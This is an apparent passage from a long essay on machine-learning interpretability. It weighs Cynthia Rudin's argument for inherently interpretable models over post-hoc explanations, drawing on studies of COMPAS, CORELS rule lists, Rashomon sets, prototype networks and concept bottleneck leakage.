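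Testing at new hospitals wouldn't reveal a misleading feature that occurs everywhere. Suppose that technicians at every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would then make the same predictions on all available images and have identical validation records. To tell them apart, someone would have to create a new kind of image, such as one of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or find a ward where everyone is positioned alike. This is also a problem for reliabilists, because the network that detects the position would fail as soon as a hospital changed how it positions patients.

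Oh and Jin add that even a model that matched the phenomenon on every input could use a different mechanism. The bank's point-adding software and the rule "(A and B) or C", for example, give the same outputs through different mechanisms. Their conclusion is most convincing for mechanisms. If the inputs are things people can manipulate, such as drug doses, a model that was right about every input would at least show what each dose does.

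Rudin asks whether an explanation is true of the model, whereas Oh and Jin assume it is and ask what we can conclude from it about the world. An interpretable model wouldn't solve their problem, because a short rule that predicts disease from a patient's position is easy to read but a bad account of the disease. They still accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that scientists bring other evidence, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

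### Do people notice unfaithful explanations?

If people could tell when an explanation was unfaithful, its errors would do less harm. In a relevant experiment, Han and colleagues showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students four images for each of three tasks. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model behind each image, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and were told that every model was 97% accurate. Each saliency map highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant region and had a faithfulness score near 0 or near 1. This score was supposed to be the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model gave similar outputs.

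One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest x-rays, which doctors can do and most students can't. In the other two, participants classified butterflies. The researchers taught both groups to distinguish two species, but taught only the students to distinguish males from females, so that the doctors were the laypeople. The average changes in trust for the x-rays were:

| Comparison | Doctors | Students |
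|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low score, relevant region | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant region | +0.11 | +0.09 |

The second row shows the clearest mistake. A score near 0 means that the map gives almost no information about the model, so the highlighted region shouldn't affect anyone's trust, but it still raised the doctors' trust by more than a point. Participants who knew how to classify the butterflies, including students, made the same mistake.

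Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but their evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it came from the butterflies. For x-rays with a relevant region highlighted, a high score raised the doctors' trust more than the students', though neither effect was significant.

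The experiment doesn't show whether people can spot an unfaithful explanation unaided, because every map came with a score. But experts who are misled by a plausible map despite a warning are unlikely to do better without the warning.

### When approximation is harmless

An approximate explanation does little harm if its readers know its purpose, how often it is wrong, and where. Suppose the bank's planning department uses "deny if C" to forecast the number of refusals. Analysts have found that the rule is wrong for 2% of applicants, all of whom have a short history, a past default and no recent missed payment. The department can add them to the forecast or ignore them. Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time doesn't apply here, because the department knows which cases the rule gets wrong.

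The same rule could mislead a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. For her, the bank would have to run the model on altered applications and measure how often people who followed the advice would get the loan. High output agreement isn't enough, as the example of the penalty interest rate showed. Suzuki and Wang's proposal to explain only the behaviour that matters for an application depends on the same kind of check.

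Analysts who know where an explanation fails can usually correct it, here by adding the applicants it leaves out. They can then use "Deny if C" as shorthand for the corrected explanation, as a physicist uses the ideal gas law at low pressure. Analysts who don't know where the explanation fails can't correct it, and the success of the gas law gives them no reason to trust it.

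## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

An approximate explanation is worth having only if there is a reason to keep the black box, and that reason is usually accuracy. If a complicated model diagnoses 91% of patients correctly and a readable one 90%, a hospital that uses the readable model on 10,000 patients will misdiagnose 100 more of them. Many patients would prefer the more accurate model even if nobody could explain its diagnoses.

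Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as credit files or criminal records. She argues that once such data has been preprocessed, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Tuning one algorithm can change the results more than switching to another. She also criticises a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for showing accuracy falling as interpretability rises with no supporting data and no units on the axes.

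If a complicated class of models includes all the simple ones, its best member must fit the training data at least as well as the best simple model. But a flexible model can fit noise in that data, so it may do worse on new cases. Whether an interpretable model is less accurate on new cases therefore has to be measured for each task.

### A model with three rules

Rudin's main example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County will be arrested within two years:

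1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the complete model. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it in the records ProPublica had collected. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), a group that includes Rudin, describe the algorithm in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It looks for the list with the lowest score

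R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule, and the last line of the list is free. For the Broward data, λ was 0.005 and there were about 6,217 people to learn from, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it got at least 32 more people right.

CORELS chose from about 122 conditions, each made up of one or two facts, such as "male" and "aged 18 to 20". The best list can't have more than 100 rules, because the penalty alone would then exceed 0.5. A list with no rules that always predicts the more common outcome scores at most 0.5. Even with this limit, there are more than 10¹⁸¹ possible lists.

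CORELS avoids checking most rule lists by proving that they can't beat the best one found so far. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so rules added at the end of a list can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. A list's score is the fraction of people it misclassifies plus 0.005 per rule, and lower is better. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.345, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of people. Every list that starts with those two rules scores at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35, so CORELS discards them all.

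CORELS also discards any list with a rule that decides fewer than 0.5% of the cases, since deleting that rule would lower the score. If two lists start with the same rules in a different order, both leave the same cases for later rules, so CORELS continues only with the better start. When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that the search took under a minute on the Broward data.

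### The rules against COMPAS

The proof covers only the training data and lists built from those conditions, so Angelino and colleagues also tested the method on people outside the training data. They divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part with a list learned from the other nine. The ten lists differed slightly from the one above, for example by using ages 21 to 22 in the second rule. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The difference is three or four people in a test set of 692, much less than the variation between test sets. None of the eight other algorithms they tried, including random forests, was significantly better.

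Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS without sex as an input, using only age and prior offences. In all ten runs it found the same two rules, which predict arrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. A linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, and so were people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives the participants' overall accuracy as 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

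equivant, the owner of COMPAS, objected that Dressel and Farid had no independent validation sample. CORELS had a similar advantage, because its lists were tested on new people but had learned from the same county's records. They might do less well elsewhere.

These results are strong evidence that Broward County gained little accuracy from a secret model, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complicated ones in general. About 46% of the people in the data reoffended, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone is right 54% of the time, and every method improved on this by only about 12 points. Age and criminal history may contain too little information for a complicated model to predict any better. When people with identical features have different outcomes, any model that uses only those features must be wrong about some of them.

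Results from other recidivism data also favour simple models. In a review table in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, performed best in five of the seven machine-learning studies that used them. But a logistic regression with a hundred features is hard to read, so these results don't show that a short model would have been accurate enough.

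Angelino and colleagues also predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched or frisked. Police found weapons in about 5% of these cases, so a model that always predicts "no weapon" would be about 95% accurate but would never identify one. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, identified the largest share of weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS identified an intermediate share, with relatively few false alarms. Whether its short list of rules performs worse than the other models here depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

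### The power grid and the credit challenge

Rudin favours interpretable models partly because of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved much more when the team could interpret the results, because interpreting them exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models with meaningful features.

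So a comparison on a fixed dataset can underestimate readable models, because it leaves out what people learn from reading them. But Rudin doesn't say how large the improvement was, and her example doesn't show that the final model had to be readable. A team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. In the grid project, the small differences between algorithms suggest that this would have improved accuracy very little.

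In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. The organisers hadn't asked for an interpretable model because they hadn't expected one to be possible. Rudin and her colleagues submitted one anyway, an additive model that sums one curve per feature, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data.

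Rudin took part in both cases, and the account of them is her own. They show that a black box is sometimes unnecessary even when experts assume it is needed, but two successes can't show how often this happens.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. It rests on the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a class whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The argument has five steps:

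1. Data are finite. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.
2. Data are noisy. Borrowers with identical files don't all repay, so no model can predict every case.
3. Many models therefore perform about as well as the best one, and they can be very different. Two models that are each wrong about 34% of defendants could disagree about as many as 68% of them.
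4. A large and varied set of models probably includes some that a simpler model can approximate closely.
5. So an accurate simple model probably exists.

The third step is easy to confirm. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment that generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from the COMPAS data, using only six yes-or-no variables. They all have the same form, so they illustrate the number of nearly optimal models better than their variety.

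The fourth step is a conjecture. Rudin writes that she "suspects" large Rashomon sets are common and that they "probably" contain simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to establish when this is true.

Semenova and colleagues' first theorem assumes that at least one simple model is nearly as good on new data as the best complicated model, with an error rate at most γ higher. Developers can then search only the simple models. With 6,217 training cases, they can be 95% confident that the best simple model's training error will be at most γ plus 1.6 percentage points above the lowest error any complicated model could achieve on new data. But whether such a simple model exists is the point in dispute, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because it concerns errors on the whole population.

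They then calculate how likely the assumption is to hold if the simple class is a random sample of the complicated one. Suppose there are 100,000 complicated models and 1% of them are near-best. A random sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, because the chance that none of the 526 is near-best is about 0.5%. If only 0.1% are near-best, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

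This calculation shows why the size of the Rashomon set might matter, but real simple models aren't a random sample. Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial, and suggest that simple models may still be spread fairly evenly among complicated ones. "Simple" in this theorem also means only that the class has fewer members, so a random sample of 526 unreadable networks would count as a simple class.

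Another of their theorems drops the random sampling and instead assumes that every near-best complicated model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model changes its errors only slightly. If the near-best set contains many models that are far apart, each has its own simple neighbour, so there are at least that many accurate simple models. Here too, the existence of an accurate simple model follows mainly from the first assumption, because one near-best model with a close simple neighbour is enough. The theorem adds a minimum for how many there must be.

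Approximation theory can sometimes guarantee such neighbours, but they may be far too large to read. Semenova and colleagues list a result for functions made of constant pieces, like the predictions of a decision tree. The error bound is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces.

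Their experiments are more encouraging. They made decision trees deeper, or polynomials more complicated, on 52 public datasets. In every case, the best model's error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of near-best models in the class, which they call the Rashomon ratio, began to shrink. This is evidence against needlessly deep trees, but a tree may already be too large to read by the time the error levels off.

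*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that developers who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to do well. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the model class became more complex. But a class of very short models can have a high ratio even if they all predict badly, because Semenova and colleagues define near-best as close to the best model *of the same class*.

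They recommend running several standard algorithms first. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and it is worth searching for a readable model. This is a sensible way to decide whether to search, but it doesn't prove that the search will succeed. A random forest, a boosted model and a neural network could do equally well because they have all learned the same complicated pattern.

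### Where readability does cost accuracy

Additive models do worse when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose patients with a gene variant recover only if they take a drug, and patients without the variant recover only if they don't take it. An additive model gives points for the variant and points for the drug, and predicts recovery if the total is above a threshold. The totals for "both" and "neither" add up to the same number as the totals for "variant only" and "drug only", so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. If the four groups are equally large, the best additive model classifies 75% of patients correctly, while a decision tree that splits on the variant and then the drug classifies all of them correctly.

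*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as weaker on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, but still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also reports that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, so an interpretable model that matches a neural network may still be less accurate than the best black box.

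Experiments for *XNNTab* (2025) suggest that developers who choose a standard interpretable model often give up some accuracy. XNNTab, a neural network for tables that is meant to be interpretable, outperformed the standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on one. It matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and was slightly below it on four.

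Rudin would distrust this comparison because the inventors of one of the methods ran it. She complains that journals reward large performance gaps, which encourages researchers to choose favourable datasets and put less effort into tuning competing methods. Her complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to comparisons run by inventors of interpretable models, including her own group.

Developers can reduce the accuracy gap by adding terms for pairs of features to an additive model. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, so they have to choose a few. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using tabular foundation models to help choose them. These are neural networks trained on many tables that can predict from a new one without being retrained. The black box would then help build the readable model. Rudin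 accepts this use of black boxes, but she made her claim that algorithms perform alike on tables before tabular foundation models such as TabPFN existed, so it was not based on them.

Pair terms also make a model harder to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that current programs produce contours for pairs that are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. An additive model can therefore count as interpretable in a benchmark without being readable in practice. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to one simple shape, based on a bell curve. On six tabular datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with pairs. More shapes made the model more accurate but gave people more to inspect.

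How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on how readable it has to be. When someone reports that one matched a black box, the number of rules or curves in the interpretable model matters as much as its accuracy. The three CORELS rules are easy to read, but they predict an outcome that no method predicts well.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin doesn't claim that algorithms perform alike on photographs or recorded speech, where the raw features are pixels or sound samples that mean little on their own. Deep learning has brought large gains on such data because the network learns its own features. A rule such as "if pixel 340 is bright, predict a sparrow" would be short but inaccurate, because the bird can be anywhere in the picture. Readable models for this kind of data therefore have to build on learned features. Rudin reports that networks which compare parts of a picture with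 parts of training pictures have been roughly as accurate as the networks they were derived from. They are much less readable than a short rule list, though, because a deep network makes the comparison.

Text is sometimes easier to model interpretably because people can turn it into a table. The trouble tickets in the grid project were free text, yet the best predictors used a few meaningful features. This works if analysts know what to extract. It helps little with translation or open-ended writing, where the output is also text. Interpretable language models also have drawbacks.

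### Costs other than accuracy

Interpretable models can also be harder to build. Experts have to decide what would make a model interpretable in their field and which features it should use. One of Rudin's collaborators, a physician, spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand to make a scoring system, a model that adds up small whole numbers of points. He then used an algorithm called RiskSLIM to help. Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions this effort is better than ending up with a flawed model, but admits that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

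Limits on size also make the computation harder. A scoring system with 20 features and points from −10 to 10 has 21²⁰ possible versions, about 3 × 10²⁶. Software can adjust a neural network's weights gradually by following derivatives, but this doesn't work directly for whole numbers or rules. Angelino and colleagues measured how quickly the work grows on the New York search data, with 46 conditions. At λ = 0.01, the best list had three rules. CORELS found it in less than a hundredth of a second but needed 70 seconds in total to prove it was the best. At λ = 0.0025, the best lists had six to ten rules, and the whole process took about 27 minutes.

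The drawback of interpretable models that Rudin finds hardest to avoid is that companies can lose revenue. If a firm charges for each prediction and its model is just three rules, customers can stop paying and apply the rules themselves. This may also discourage useful inventions. Rudin mentions BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires when other models showed it was dangerous. She concedes that the company might never have developed its technology if it had had to make its models transparent.

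Simple models also save money and reduce mistakes in use. If clerks enter each answer with a 1% chance of error, 23% of forms will contain at least one mistake in the 26 items that can affect COMPAS's violent score, compared with 3% for the three facts in the CORELS rules. Rudin makes roughly this calculation for all 130 COMPAS answers, which gives 73% but exaggerates the risk. Not every mistake changes a prediction, but a model that is slightly more accurate on clean test data could lose that advantage when its inputs contain errors.

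## Are inherently interpretable models transparent to their users?

An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. But a bank could publish a complete and correct list of its model's rules, and customers could still misread them. Whether people understand such a model depends on them as well as on the model, and only experiments can show whether it helps them make better decisions.

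### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people who call a model transparent may mean different things. In the strictest sense, simulatability, a person can work through every step from the input and the model's parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. The three rules that predict arrest in Broward County pass this test, but a linear model with 10,000 features does not, even though each step is a simple multiplication. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and says that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

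Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. A tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, which nobody could keep in mind, but an applicant has to answer only ten of them.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself. Even a small linear model can lack this property. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, a model without age could make the vaccine look harmful.

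Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single best solution, but they generally can't prove this for deep networks. Such a proof doesn't explain why a particular borrower was refused a loan.

Making a model more transparent in one way can make it less transparent in another. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete with neural networks, and a short formula doesn't help much if nobody can say what its inputs mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's distinctions, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

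### Conditions the prediction doesn't need

People usually explain a decision tree's prediction by reading off the path, the series of conditions that leads to it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that paths often contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

Suppose the bank writes its rule "(A and B) or C" as a tree that checks first for a recent missed payment (C), then for a short history (A) and then for a past default (B). For an applicant with only problems A and B, the path to refusal is "no missed payment, short history, past default". The first condition is unnecessary because A and B are enough to refuse her. It is also confusing, because it is a point in her favour listed among the reasons for refusal.

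Asking the questions in a different order wouldn't solve this. In any tree for this rule, the applicant with all three problems follows some path to refusal:

- If that path tests only C, the path for someone with only A and B has to include "no missed payment", to keep the two apart.
- If it tests only A and B, the path for someone with only C has to include the absence of A or B, although C alone is enough.
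- If it tests anything more, it already contains an unnecessary condition.

Izza and colleagues prove that a tree avoids the problem only if its predictions follow from minimal reasons that never apply to the same input. They consider this very unlikely in practice. A path can also contain many unnecessary conditions. If a bank refuses anyone with at least one of 20 warning signs, an exact tree must have a path with 20 conditions for some applicant who has only one sign.

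They also examined published trees from programs that search for the best small tree. Between 55% and 75% of the paths had unnecessary conditions, and one path with five conditions needed only two. Their earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), reports trees in which up to 98% of possible inputs follow a path with unnecessary conditions. Rule lists can have the same fault. In the Broward County model, the third rule predicts arrest for defendants with more than three prior offences, but it is used only when the first two rules don't apply. Since those two rules also predict arrest, having more than three priors is enough by itself for the model to predict arrest.

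Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving succinct explanations. This is too harsh on small trees, because most people can follow a path with five conditions, each of which is true and describes a step the tree took. The danger is that readers will treat each condition as a reason, which Izza and colleagues worry could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

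The repair is easy, because the drop-one algorithm for abductive explanations takes negligible time on a tree. The shortened reason is still a post-hoc explanation, so even a readable tree needs such explanations, though its form makes them quick to compute.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total to test whether people use a readable model better than a hidden one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some could see its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of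 the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by accepting the model's prediction than by adjusting it. Showing all eight coefficients seems to have been the least helpful, since in the first two experiments people who saw them made the largest errors both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating prices.

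The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. Everyone who had a model's help overestimated the price compared with people who had none. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than those who couldn't.

This result depended on the procedure. It recurred in the second experiment, which used typical American prices, but not in the third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It appeared again in the fourth, but essentially vanished when a message warned participants about the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, a bank or hospital could avoid the problem by having staff judge a case before seeing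 the model, or by flagging unusual cases.

The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee and used one simple model, so the findings may not extend to a doctor who uses the same scoring system every day. The experiments also aren't evidence for post-hoc explanations over readable models, because no participant received a post-hoc explanation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves defend transparency with an example from their work. They could invent the misleading apartment because they had read the coefficients and noticed that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. The participants had the same coefficients, but they were busy estimating prices and weren't looking for faults.

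### A spike at age 38

Data scientists look for faults in models as part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed eleven of them at a large technology company. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP scores for a set of boosted trees. Both models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed that something was wrong. One who used the additive model saw the peak at 38, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same type of employer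 under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. In the single-feature plots, one axis shows how much the feature adds to the model's score. Fewer than 2% of respondents described this axis accurately, and 48% did not understand it at all. These figures combine users of both tools, so they don't show how well people read additive models alone.

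Some of the survey's other results support Rudin. People using the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than people using SHAP, and with less mental effort. When the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, users of the additive model had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. The two groups saw explanations of different models, which weakens the comparison, though the models were almost equally accurate.

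The curve shown to the participant who accepted the peak at 38 was faithful to the model, which did treat 38-year-olds differently. The participant's mistake was to assume that there must be a good reason for this. Training might help users avoid this mistake. In the survey, people who read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, though the analysis was exploratory and can't show cause and effect.

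### "This looks like that"

ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Rudin helped to develop, compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are small patches of training pictures. A version for 200 species of bird has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. It might assign a bird to a species because the head looks like one prototype and the wing looks like another. Rudin argues that these comparisons are not a post-hoc explanation, because the network uses them to compute its answer.

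Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe the steps. An ordinary neural network first converts each region of the picture into a list of numbers. ProtoPNet then measures the distance d between this list and the list for a prototype, and calculates the similarity

s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)],

where ε is a small positive number. A distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a score of 4, which is very high in practice, requires a distance of about 0.02. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps the score of the best-matching region, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the species.

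The explanation is faithful in that the network does compute these scores. But the distance is between lists of numbers produced by a network that people can't interpret, and two patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person.

Hoffmann and colleagues show this in two experiments. In the first, they altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to see. In their examples, a network that had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph now matched it even more strongly to the stomach, but still identified the species correctly. In the second, they compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which left slight traces. Networks trained on these pictures found strong matches in compressed test pictures, but the match scores fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people.

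The faint noise shows that the model is fragile, but the explanation is still accurate, because the network really did match a head to a stomach. Someone also has to craft that noise deliberately. The compression experiment is more damaging. It is also more realistic, because hospitals often combine images from different sources. A user who sees two matching heads will think that the shape or colour of the head matters, when the match depends partly on traces of compression. The explanation correctly shows which patches match but not why they match, so Rudin's complaint about saliency maps also applies to her own kind of network.

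Hoffmann and colleagues still say that prototype networks usually make decisions people can understand. They found that training on altered pictures makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy.

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), nearly 1,000 people tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions with explanations and had to pick the correct one, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures cover all four methods, two of which use heat maps instead of prototypes. For the prototype models, participants also rated how similar the matched patches were, and their judgements differed from the models'.

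*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this test was unfair to prototype models. The participants had to rate a vague idea on a fine scale, which people do unreliably. They also didn't see the similarity scores that ProtoPNet bases its decision on.

Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies couldn't cope with the full versions. ProtoTree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions. The objection is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that ordinary users could follow the complete computation. Participants did value the simplified explanations enough to want a model without explanations to be about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it.

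### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model is designed to avoid the problem of unnamed similarities by basing its predictions on concepts that people have named. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions. The first converts the input x into concept scores ĉ, and the second converts ĉ into the prediction. To train the first, developers need examples with concept labels, such as whether each applicant's debts are high.

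Concept scores can carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, a fault known as leakage. Suppose a bank's network reads account histories and scores two concepts, "high debts" and "unstable income". Missed payments would also help predict default, but the bank has not included a concept for them. The function that scores the concepts could then learn to give "high debts" a score of 0.91 for people with high debts and no missed payments, and 0.97 for people with both. The function that makes the decision from these scores could learn to refuse anyone whose "high debts" score is above 0.94. A loan officer would read 0.97 as near certainty about the debts, when the extra 0.06 stands for a missed payment.

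According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), this is why people can't read a leaky score as the probability that the concept is present. Leakage also makes correcting the model risky. If the officer confirms that an applicant's debts are high and changes her score for that concept from 0.91 to 1, the model will refuse her as if she had missed a payment.

Some repairs change the training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that developers can train the two functions together, train the second on the first one's scores, or train them independently. With independent training, the second function learns from the true yes-or-no labels, so it can't learn a threshold such as 0.94. Another repair is to round each score to yes or no before the second function uses it, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. Some information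 could still leak if the first function output "yes" for "high debts" when someone had low debts but had missed a payment, but comparing the outputs with the true labels would at least reveal the error.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a more general approach, the information bottleneck, which rewards a representation for keeping the necessary information about a concept and discarding everything else. According to the paper, concept embedding models, which replace each score with a list of numbers to improve accuracy, tend to worsen leakage.

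*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs. Task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the final label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
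| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The results fit the warning about embeddings, though they come from only one training run per design. The energy-based model looks nearly perfect only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores can accurately describe the picture without being the reasons for the prediction, a fault it shares with plausible but unfaithful post-hoc explanations. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of transparency only if the model uses its concepts.

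Some developers deliberately let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several designs give the second function direct access to an unrestricted representation of the input, and that removing this access can greatly reduce accuracy. A developer who only wants accurate predictions therefore has a good reason to keep the bypass, but the concepts then explain only part of each prediction. In the bank's case, it would be better to add "missed a payment" to the concepts, so that the model could use this information openly. Someone would first have to discover that the concept was missing, and then label the training examples for it.

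## Should high-stakes decisions be reserved for interpretable models?

Even if every post-hoc explanation were true, Rudin would still have practical reasons to prefer interpretable models for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment. People have to enter a model's inputs, repair it when it fails, and combine its output with information it wasn't given, and she thinks a black box makes all of this harder.

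### Facts outside the database

A judge often knows something that a risk score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for it themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers it will leave it out of the decision.

A list of the inputs would be enough to correct that mistake, even if the formula stayed secret. It would help less with facts the model may cover indirectly. Suppose a defendant has just found a steady job, and the judge believes this halves the odds of rearrest. If the score puts the risk at 40% and doesn't factor in work, the odds fall from 2:3 to 1:3 and the risk falls to 25%. If the score already uses answers about work, the right adjustment is smaller, and in a complicated model it may differ between defendants.

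The three CORELS rules use only age, sex and prior offences, so the judge can see that they leave out employment. But they output only "arrest" or "no arrest", so she has no risk figure to adjust. A readable scoring system that converts points into a risk would serve her better. Even then, she might not adjust it well. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting an obviously bad prediction.

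### Two models to debug

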